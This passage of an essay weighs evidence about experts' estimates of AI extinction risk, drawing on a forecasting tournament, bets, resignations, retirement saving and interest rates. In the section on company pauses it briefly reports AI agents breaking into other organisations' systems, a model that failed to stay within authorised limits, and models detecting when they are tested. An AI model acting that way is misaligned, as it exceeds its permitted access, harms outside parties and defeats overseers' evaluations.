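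The experiment in which example odds made people's estimates nearly a million times lower was part of the same project. Without the examples, the public's median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the experts' and the superforecasters' medians. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the smallest odds from the list, and several people chose the smallest that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was as low as anything on the list. When Karger spoke in 2024, nobody had tried example odds on the experts or superforecasters. But the superforecasters' median for 2030 was one in a million, so a percentage scale didn't stop them from giving tiny numbers.

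The gap between superforecasters and experts matters for only some decisions. Matt Clancy, who studied whether faster science does more good than harm, got very different results depending on whose forecasts he used. But both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. The superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only when they divided $50 billion from scratch at the end of the tournament.

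### How far four months of argument moved them

Between the first stage and the last, the experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, and the ratio of the two medians fell from 12 to 8. In log-odds, which suit small probabilities better, the gap narrowed by less than a fifth.

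The superforecasters also moved away from the experts. Any convergence came entirely from the experts, and some of it may reflect dropout rather than persuasion. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If a third of the AI experts began at 3% or lower and were twice as likely to stay as the others, half of those who remained would be at 3% or lower, and the median would have dropped from 6% to 3% without anybody changing their mind. Karger thinks the people who left would not have changed their views much anyway. That is a reason to trust the final medians, but dropout could still explain the fall. He also warns that the change was found to be statistically significant by treating the forecasts as independent, although the participants had spent months talking to each other.

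Participants had many complaints about the debates. One doubted that written comments posted hours or days apart could settle such complicated questions, and had wanted to arrange calls. Another spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, but most replies took more than a week to arrive, and by then this person had forgotten the details. The same participant found other people's notes hasty and hard to read, and never connected with anyone on the team. A third wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". Some of the worried participants thought the sceptics were uninformed, and at least one sceptic complained that most of the worried participants had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

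Karger read the exchanges during the tournament, and he agrees that their quality varied. Some impressed him, and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. He now thinks the organisers should have asked fewer questions and given the arguments more structure.

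Poor debates are enough to explain much of the lack of convergence, but not all of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which sceptics and worried participants spent 25 to 100 hours each, could summarise each other's arguments well, and still disagreed.

### Extreme in the long run only

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article about the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that the failure to converge would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing faint clues about the distant future, as ideal Bayesian reasoners would. It is less puzzling, they argue, if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely as the chance of "embarrassing accuracy feedback" falls. In support, they note that strong proponents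 of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and his colleagues had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and had found hardly any short-range questions on which the two groups' medians were far apart. This fits the finding about time spans.

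Confirmation-seeking and sincere disagreement would both produce this pattern. A forecaster can exaggerate the risk of extinction by 2100 without soon looking foolish, which isn't true of next year's benchmark scores. But suppose two sincere forecasters agree about everything AI will do by 2024 and both put the chance of superintelligence by 2100 at 60%. One thinks a superintelligence would have a 30% chance of killing everyone, and the other thinks 0.5%. Their estimates for 2100 are 18% and 0.3%, a factor of 60 apart, and no short-range question in the tournament would have revealed any difference. Since both explanations predict the pattern about equally well, its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

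In the tournament's other forecasts, AI experts and superforecasters were fairly close on what AI would be able to do but far apart on its effects. The experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060, and they expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038 and 2050 respectively. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. The ratio between their estimates was roughly the same for extinction. This suggests that the experts generally expect AI to transform the world, for better or worse, and are not just drawn to evidence of doom. It isn't conclusive, because forecasters won't soon be held to account for a wrong growth forecast for 2100 either.

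However, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. A worry based only on a model of how superintelligence might behave wouldn't explain their estimates for nuclear war. Karger suggests that some people see the world as fragile and others see it as resilient, or that some expect AI to make the other dangers worse, but he can't distinguish these explanations from general optimism and pessimism. Even a general pessimist could be sincere, so this result doesn't show that anyone was looking for confirmation.

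The confirmation-seeking explanation should apply to sceptics as well, since someone who is sure that AI is harmless also faces no embarrassing feedback before 2100. Whether a sceptic's forecast looks extreme depends on whether its distance from the typical estimate is measured in percentage points or log-odds. If the typical estimate is 0.38%, a person who says 20% is almost 20 percentage points away, and a person who says one in a million is less than half a point away. In log-odds, the second person is about twice as far from the typical estimate as the first. Percentage points therefore make it look as if only worried people give extreme forecasts.

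Whether disagreement grows with time also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. The experts' median probability of extinction exceeds the superforecasters' by 0.02 percentage points for 2030 and by 2.6 points for 2100, but the ratio between the medians falls from 200 for 2030 to 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about the date with the shortest wait for an answer. We would expect the opposite if a longer wait for feedback increased disagreement. However, forecasters may have treated the 2030 medians, one in a million and one in 5,000, as both meaning "no".

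### Expecting others to agree

The overestimates of other people's forecasts look more like a mistake, but they can be partly rational. A person's own opinion is a small piece of evidence about what people think. Someone who has no idea how common high estimates are might consider every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. She should then expect two-thirds of the others to have a high estimate if her own is high, and a third if her own is low. When only a fifth of people have high estimates, both guesses are too high, but the guess of someone with a high estimate is much further off.

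This excuse weakens quickly as people see more estimates, though. Suppose each of them then sees the estimates of ten other people, two of which are high. The worried forecaster should now expect 31% of people to have high estimates, and the other should expect 23%. The gap between them has shrunk from 33 points to 8. By the end of the tournament, participants had read their teammates' forecasts for months and had also seen other teams' forecasts. If the strong proponents were still overestimating everyone else by then, treating their own opinions as evidence can't explain much of the error. The people they knew might explain more. An expert whose colleagues and friends all worry about AI has seen far more than ten estimates, most of them high, and could sincerely misjudge what a group of superforecasters believes.

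The pattern also weakens another of the tournament's results as evidence that better judges of people are better judges of AI. In both groups, people who predicted others well gave lower estimates of risk themselves, as the bottom rows of the table show. But there were about three superforecasters for every AI expert, and most superforecasters gave low estimates. If everybody tends to assume that others agree with them, people with low estimates will be right about most of the others simply because they are in the majority. If worried experts had outnumbered superforecasters three to one, the same tendency would have made the worried experts look like the better predictors.

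Hadshar reports that the superforecasters predicted the experts' forecasts about as well as the experts themselves did, even though they disagreed with those forecasts. So they seem to have roughly understood the experts' views without being convinced by them, rather than only projecting their own views onto the experts.

### Scoring the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes, including on four tests of AI: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

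| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. How much this should raise a listener's opinion of the experts depends on whether the four results count as four surprises or one. If the results were independent, the probabilities in each column can be multiplied, and the experts' forecasts made this set of results about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. But all four results happened because language models improved faster than people expected. If they count as a single surprise of average size, the likelihood ratio is about 2.8 in the experts' favor.

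A listener who initially trusted the groups equally would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.7%. Treating the benchmarks as a test of who is right about extinction would raise that estimate to 2.3% with the smaller ratio and almost 3% with the larger one. Even this modest increase depends on the assumption that people who are right about benchmarks are also right about extinction.

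The superforecasters' own answers suggest only a loose connection between their views on AI progress and their estimates of extinction risk. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can replace human labour completely, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still 6 times the superforecasters', down from about 9 times. When artificial general intelligence was instead defined by very rapid economic growth, the ratio fell to 3. Superforecasters who accept that they underestimated the speed of AI progress therefore have a reason to raise their estimates severalfold, but most would still end up well below the experts.

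The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but not overall. On questions within their own fields, the experts' accuracy was nearly identical to the superforecasters'. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Climate technology helps explain why the experts' advantage on AI did not carry over. The median superforecaster expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results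 on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency of specialists to expect quick progress in their own fields.

Members of the public did much worse than either group, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that assumed current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which shows that many individual errors cancelled out. But on AI benchmarks and climate technology, both groups erred in the same direction.

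### Did the better forecasters worry more?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had given distinctly high or low estimates, a listener would have had some reason to follow them.

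The sample is too small for this result to rule out a modest correlation. With the roughly 118 people who answered the AI questions, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.18 and 0.18. For the 30 AI experts alone, the range is from −0.36 to 0.36.

A correlation of 0.18 is small, but it could matter because the estimates vary so widely. Suppose one standard deviation in people's estimates corresponds to a factor of about seven. The estimates of the most and least accurate quarters of participants could then typically differ by a factor of two and a half, in either direction, without the study reliably detecting it. The study would probably have detected a difference as large as the eightfold gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

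Noise in the accuracy scores makes a link between skill and worry even harder to detect. The scores rest on only 38 questions, many about unlikely events that didn't happen, and chance affects who does well on the rest. If luck made up 60% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would show up as about 0.19, roughly the smallest the study could detect. The scores also combine questions on AI with others on bioweapons, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may be a poor guide to how well someone understands AI.

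A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that several forecasters with outstanding results in another contest, including the group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that these people belong to overlapping communities, so this anecdotal evidence doesn't settle the question either.

The null result undermines the confident use of track records by either side. It isn't enough for sceptics to say that people with proven skill think the risk is low, because within the tournament the more skilled forecasters were no less worried than the others. Worried experts can't say that events have proved them right in general, either. Karger expected this, and said in 2024 that it was "completely wishful thinking" to suppose that two years of results would reveal who was right about the long run.

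### The questions for 2030

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour will be 9. If it doesn't, the ratio in the superforecasters' favour will be only 0.99 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.09, which is very weak evidence, because both groups thought it unlikely.

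In 2025 the institute also announced a panel that would repeatedly ask the same experts about AI progress. Unlike the results of a one-time tournament, their answers could show whether people change their long-range estimates when a short-range forecast turns out wrong. If a superforecaster gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, and put the chance of extinction at 0.38% both before and after the gold was won, then they either never based the extinction estimate on the pace of AI progress or haven't reconsidered it.

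## What experts' actions add to their words

Anyone can state a probability of AI catastrophe by 2100, but some people who worry about AI have also given up money, jobs or plans because of that worry. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when an action reveals something that words can't, using education as his example. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but if able people find studying easier, a degree may be worth the effort only to them. The degree then shows that its holder is able, even if the course taught nothing useful.

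Under Spence's condition, an action credibly signals a belief about AI only if it is worthwhile for someone who holds the belief and not for someone who lacks it. A large sacrifice isn't enough, because the action can also bring rewards that would tempt a sceptic.

### A researcher gives up her shares

Suppose a researcher has $1 million of unvested shares, which she would lose by leaving her company today (all figures here are invented). She had meant to save the money for old age, but she thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will kill everyone before then, so the shares are worth only about $600,000 to her. A colleague who considers the risk negligible values them at the full $1 million. Leaving would also free the researcher from helping to build something she thinks is deadly, which is worth $800,000 to her. The colleague would gain only a rest, worth $100,000.

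| | Worried researcher | Unworried colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares lost | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Value of leaving in itself | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Net gain from leaving | $200,000 | −$900,000 |
| Net gain if leaving also brings attention or a better post worth $950,000 | $1,150,000 | $50,000 |

Without the outside reward, only the worried researcher leaves, and her departure reveals her belief. With it, both leave and an observer learns nothing.

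Real people vary more than this, so a reward usually weakens the inference without destroying it. If 10% of worried researchers and 2% of unworried ones would resign, a resignation has a likelihood ratio of 5, and an observer who started at 50% should be 83% sure the person is worried. If the prospect of fame raises those shares to 20% and 12%, the ratio falls to 1.7 and the observer should be only 62.5% sure. Only the reward people expect when they decide affects this calculation.

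### Resignations, a letter and pauses

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is harder than most to explain by ordinary motives such as exhaustion or a better offer. He had been there for four months, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees must stay for six before their shares vest. Someone with an ordinary motive would probably have waited another two months. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he had moved from training models to safety research a week before he resigned, so he seems to have tried a less drastic way of acting on his worries first.

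A commentary in Fortune (2026) praised him for backing his words with his own money. It added that giving up the shares protects him from the charge that he stands to make millions from Anthropic's coming stock-market listing. That protection is useful to anyone who wants an audience, so he also gained something from the sacrifice. His post had more than 115 million views by 9 September, though he could hardly have counted on that. He also still owns shares in OpenAI, which could rise in value if investors turn against Anthropic. But he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, and the slowdown he wants would probably hurt OpenAI too.

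Other researchers have resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but Mills points out that they had worked there for years and had presumably received their shares. Geoffrey Hinton also sacrificed fairly little when he left Google in May 2023. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. But he was 75 and said around the same time that he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so he would soon have lost most of what he gave up by retiring. It was probably harder for him to say that part of him regretted his life's work, although the attention he received may have made up for it.

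In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and it becomes safer as the list grows, because a company can't easily punish hundreds of people at once. Once enough colleagues have signed, refusing may even be more awkward than signing. A signature also shows agreement with a text rather than a number, and people who put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and at 60% can often sign the same text. The letter is better evidence of how many people are willing to speak up than of how worried any one of them is.

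Companies have also delayed their own work. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Delays are expensive for companies in a race. But both companies had recently found that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and concerns about customers, lawsuits and regulators would have given even executives with a p(doom) of zero reasons to pause. The pauses are good evidence that the companies find their present systems hard to contain, but they hardly help to show whether the executives put the risk of extinction at 1% or 30%.

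Making a sacrifice for a belief can show only that a person sincerely holds it. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that Judgement Day would come on 21 May. He was clearly sincere, but he was wrong. If researchers would be nearly as likely to assign a high probability to AI catastrophe in a world where AI is safe as in one where catastrophe is coming, proof that a researcher sincerely does so is only weak evidence of catastrophe, and a larger sacrifice can't make it stronger.

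The exception would be a sacrifice prompted by evidence that outsiders can't see. Coxon told Mills that AI models now detect when someone is testing them and that companies racing each other have to cut corners, but he also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His reasons are serious, but outsiders already knew most of them.

### Why people who fear AI go on building it

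Coxon wrote that people often respond to such warnings by asking why the researchers are still building AI if they believe it could kill everyone. He gave different answers for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he thought OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic staff understand the risks but think they should develop powerful AI first because no rival would be as responsible.

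That reasoning is consistent with a high p(doom). Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30% if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 25% if her own company does. She can believe her work makes the world safer and still expect a 25% chance of catastrophe. Others, such as Hubinger, work on alignment, and someone with his job could reasonably think resigning would increase the danger.

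Money can keep a worried person in her job too. If the researcher in the table had $5 million of unvested shares, they would be worth $3 million to her even after allowing for the risk of extinction, and she would stay. Staying is therefore only weak evidence that someone isn't worried. If 90% of worried researchers and 98% of unworried ones stay, the likelihood ratio for worry is 0.92, which lowers an observer's probability that a researcher who stays is worried from 50% to 48%. The small number of resignations is little reason to dismiss the warnings, because nearly all researchers stay whatever they believe.

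Still, the argument about irresponsible rivals is convenient for people whose salaries depend on building AI. In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces, Coxon calls joining the race an arrogant gamble that should require extraordinary confidence that there is no better course. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies to limit their pace, and thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models. This suggests that support for a verifiable halt is a better test of people's motives than resignation, because those who build AI only because rivals would do it worse should support a halt that binds the rivals too, while those who want to build it anyway will look for reasons to oppose one.

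### How to bet on the end of the world

A bet should reveal beliefs more precisely than a career does, because it comes with odds. But an ordinary bet on extinction, like an ordinary scoring rule, fails because nobody will be left to pay the pessimist if he is right.

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, so the pessimist has to be paid first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), the world hasn't ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".

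Let p be the pessimist's credence that the world will end before the deadline, T the number of years until then, and d the yearly rate at which he discounts money he would have if the world survived. The bet is worth taking for him if

100 > (1 − p) × 200 ÷ (1 + d)ᵀ

which is the same as

p > 1 − (1 + d)ᵀ ÷ 2

The 2017 bet was set to last about 13 years. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet, between Caplan and Greg Colbourn. Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the date the 2017 bet ends, which is less than four years away. The table rounds this up to four years.

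| Pessimist's yearly discount rate | Lowest p that justifies the 2017 bet | Lowest p that justifies the 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5.5% | any | 38% |
| 10% | any | 27% |

The calculation in the table puts Yudkowsky's credence in 2017 at 35% or more, but it works only if he had no cheaper source of money than the bet. The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differs from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid after the end of the world. Doubling the money in 13 years means paying 5.5% a year above inflation. A pessimist who can borrow at 4%, or whose savings earn less than 5.5%, can enjoy his last years more cheaply by borrowing elsewhere or spending the savings, whatever his p(doom) is.

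Caplan's side of the bet is no more revealing. His other savings would also be worthless if the world ended, so a loan at 5.5% beats a safe bond at 1% whether he thinks the risk is zero or 30%. He described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

The risk of not being repaid also distorts the odds. If Caplan thought there was a 20% chance that Yudkowsky or his heirs would forget or refuse to pay, he would expect $160 on average, a return of 3.7% a year. One of his readers suggested that this risk depends on the belief at stake, since someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for repayment. Another thought the sums were too small to show sincerity. Yudkowsky added that he had proposed the bet half as a joke. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan to bet on the world's survival.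 He warned readers that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view.

Colbourn's terms are harsher, at roughly 19% a year or more above inflation. He has said he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, so he more likely made the bet to publicize the cause than to raise money. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes an earlier €10,000 bet, which ran to the end of 2027. There he put the chance of doom at about 90% if someone builds artificial general intelligence, which he expected within five years. His opponent put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million and wanted the winnings for animal welfare charities. Two people who disagree that much would both accept a huge range of odds, so the odds they chose reveal little about either estimate. Colbourn offered to bet other people up to $250,000 but had trouble guaranteeing that he would pay.

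These problems mostly disappear when both sides will be alive to collect. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes an August 2026 bet on whether American output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. The break-even probability is 60 ÷ (60 + 240), or 20%. It is somewhat higher for anyone who expects to be rich after such a boom and so to care less about the winnings, but the bet involves no loan that would have to be separated from the forecast.

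### Pensions, debts and children

Experts who save for retirement are privately betting that the world will still be there. In November 2026, Business Insider asked six AI safety experts about their finances, and Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises their answers. The table adds details from Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), a Greek account of the same interviews.

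| Expert | Stated probability | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% for extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | pays the maximum into his pension |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | about 70% for catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | over 50% for extinction within a decade | has paid nothing into his pension for about ten years |
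| David Krueger, Evitable | over 50% for extinction, possibly within five years | spends no time on retirement planning |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% for catastrophe or extinction within several decades | saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | extinction possible, no number | hasn't changed his plans |

Yampolskiy, who gives the highest estimate, saves as much as he can. He explained that a 99.9% chance of extinction still leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and he would rather not be poor if that happens. Saving is more reasonable than this makes it sound, because his estimate covers a century. If the yearly risk were constant, he would have a 25% chance of being alive in 20 years and needing a pension, leaving aside other causes of death.

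Most estimates of p(doom) are too low to affect saving much. A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, which would reduce an expected annual return of 5% to 3.9%, so it would not be surprising if Hubinger had a pension. A 50% risk over a decade is nearly 7% a year, enough to turn the same return into a loss of 2%. Soares's decision to stop saving for retirement therefore fits his estimate, and he made it long before it could bring him publicity. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* adds that he doesn't think extinction is inevitable.

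But different beliefs can lead to the same financial choice. Elon Musk also considers retirement saving irrelevant, but he expects AI to create so much wealth that "it won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace that he avoided paying into his pension in 2023 because he wanted money he could reach quickly in a disaster (*How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*, 2023). Gleave saves more because he fears that AI will take his job. Someone who knew only their financial choices would probably misjudge what at least one of them believes.

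Caplan argues that people who took doom seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, and says he has never met one who claims to. This is a fair challenge to people with very high estimates over short periods, but it proves less than he thinks. Someone who borrows $1,000 at 10% above inflation owes about $2,600 after ten years. Even with a 50% chance of extinction before then, her expected repayment is about $1,300, more than she borrowed, so the loan isn't attractive unless she is impatient to spend. A low-interest mortgage would be a better deal, but only if she wants the house. People who hope to prevent the catastrophe also have a reason to plan for a future in which they succeed.

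Krueger has made the most far-reaching choices of the six. He turned down well-paid work in the AI industry and decided not to have children, as Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* also reports. Few people would give up having children to make an impression, so this seems good evidence that he means what he says. But people have many reasons for not having children, and one person's account can't show whether others with similar estimates make the same choice.

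### What interest rates reveal about investors

Six people's savings are a small sample, but interest rates depend on the saving of millions. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be either much richer or dead have less reason to save, so rates would have to rise to attract savings. Since real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, either such AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

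The economics is in their paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Its simplest version is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is how heavily people discount the future, g is the growth of consumption, and σ (sigma) measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth at 1%, the rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. A risk of extinction raises ρ by roughly the yearly chance of dying.

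This allows a rough test of p(doom). A 50% risk over ten years would add about 7 percentage points to the ten-year rate. That rate was 1.6% in the United States at the end of 2022, so without the risk it would have had to be below −5%, which is hard to believe. Investors clearly didn't expect a 50% chance of extinction within ten years. But a 10% risk over ten years adds only about one point, and nobody could confidently rule out a rate of 0.5% without it. Interest rates are therefore evidence of what investors think of the most alarming estimates, but they are nearly useless for learning what investors think of an estimate like Hubinger's.

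Studies of individuals support the claim that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite one from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another study they cite, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In the paper's own data from many countries, real interest rates rose by about half a percentage point on average when expected growth rose by one point, but changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the movement in rates.

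Critics have mostly attacked the argument about growth. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, as Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports. Gleave's reason for saving more shows how something like this could happen, since workers who fear for their jobs may save more even if the economy is about to boom. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept that growth may not raise rates if it brings new goods that people are eager to buy, though they point out that the prospect of extinction still would. But if fear of unemployment pushes rates down while fear of extinction pushes them up, rates may not change at all. Even a rise wouldn't show whether investors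 expected paradise or death, because either expectation would lead them to save less.

Markets are also especially bad at pricing extinction. An investor who is sure that everyone will die in 2035 can sell long-term bonds today, but she profits only if other investors become frightened and rates rise early enough for her to spend the money. When the market makes an ordinary mistake, well-informed investors can wait for events to prove them right, and their trades help correct the price, but investors who expect extinction have to persuade the others before it happens.

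## What disagreement among experts can show

Sacrifices and bets can show that experts mean what they say, which makes their disagreement more puzzling. Sincere, well-informed people give very different estimates and remain far apart after hearing each other's arguments. A theorem from 1976 implies that this shouldn't happen if two people are rational and each believes the other is honest.

### Why honest people should agree

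The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who meet certain conditions must assign the same probability to a claim. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups in which any member can act alone, gives the conditions. Both people must be rational Bayesians with identical priors, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if neither had private evidence. Their current probabilities and their rationality must also be common knowledge, so that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

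Suppose Ruth and Sam both start with a 10% chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. Ruth reads a confidential report with a likelihood ratio of 4, which moves her to 4 to 9, or 31%. Sam reads a different report with a ratio of 2 and moves to 2 to 9, or 18%. They can't show each other the reports, so they exchange only their probabilities. Sam knows where Ruth started, so he can infer from her 31% that her report had a ratio of 4, and he multiplies his own odds by 4. Ruth multiplies hers by 2. Both arrive at 8 to 9, or 47%.

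Both end up with higher probabilities than either began with, because each has learned that there is a second piece of bad news. This calculation assumes that the reports draw on separate facts. One exchange isn't always enough to produce agreement, but the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that people who keep announcing their updated probabilities will eventually agree, as long as the number of possibilities is finite.

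The economist Robin Hanson added that disagreement between such people can't be predictable. After Ruth announces her estimate, she shouldn't be able to foresee whether Sam's next one will be higher or lower than hers. Disagreement among AI experts clearly is predictable. It was easy to guess that Dean Ball would give a lower number than Max Tegmark, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted the experts' forecasts well without adopting them.

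In a working paper from the early 2000s, *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Hanson and Tyler Cowen, another economist, argued that differences in information can't explain why people go on disagreeing, because stating an opinion conveys the information behind it. Most people seem to assume that they reason better than those who disagree with them, yet they criticise others for assuming the same thing. Hanson and Cowen concluded that, by their own standards, most people aren't simply seeking the truth and don't treat one another as honest truth-seekers either. They count self-deception as dishonesty, so a sincere person can still be dishonest in their sense.

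Unwarranted suspicion can keep people from agreeing. Suppose a report like Ruth's would turn up 80% of the time if AI is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. Sam thinks there is an even chance that Ruth would say 31% whatever she had read, because her friends expect it. For him, the likelihood ratio of her answer falls from 4 to 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so he raises his estimate only to 25%. If a report like Sam's would turn up 80% of the time if AI is dangerous and 40% if it is safe, and Ruth has the same doubt about him, she raises hers only to 36%. Both were honest, but they remain 11 points apart and well below the 47% that their combined evidence supports. People who believe that p(doom) only signals group membership may therefore help prolong the disagreement.

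### Honest reasons to go on disagreeing

The assumption of identical priors is the easiest to reject, and *The Unilateralist’s Curse* calls it problematic. If one person starts at 25% and another at 0.1%, the first person's odds are 333 times the second's. If both see the same evidence and agree on its strength, they multiply their odds by the same number, so the ratio stays the same. Evidence strong enough to bring the second person up to 25% would take the first past 99%.

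Hanson replies by asking where the priors came from. If a researcher starts at 25% because she joined a certain reading group at university, and would have started at 0.1% had she joined the robotics club, she has little reason to trust her own starting point over the other. This argument is persuasive when the prior came from chance, but less so when it reflects years of thinking about how technologies change societies.

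Experts can't share some of their evidence, because it is confidential or because it is a feel for AI systems that comes from years of training them. Ruth and Sam managed without sharing theirs only because each knew exactly how to interpret the other's number. In real life, an estimate of 30% can come from a decade of research or an afternoon's reading, and the listener often can't tell which.

Real people also don't work out everything that follows from what they know. In a 2023 study, worried participants spent about ten minutes on a question about dangerous AI capabilities, and their median answer was 40%. When they later spent about an hour on almost the same question, the median was 25%. People whose answers change that much with more thought will sometimes disagree just because they stopped thinking at different points.

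Persistent disagreement shows that at least one of the conditions of Aumann's agreement theorem has failed, but not which one. Suppose that 95% of pairs of experts would still disagree after a long discussion if at least one of them were signalling, compared with 85% if neither were (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 1.12, so observing that a pair still disagrees would raise the probability that somebody is signalling from 50% to only 53%.

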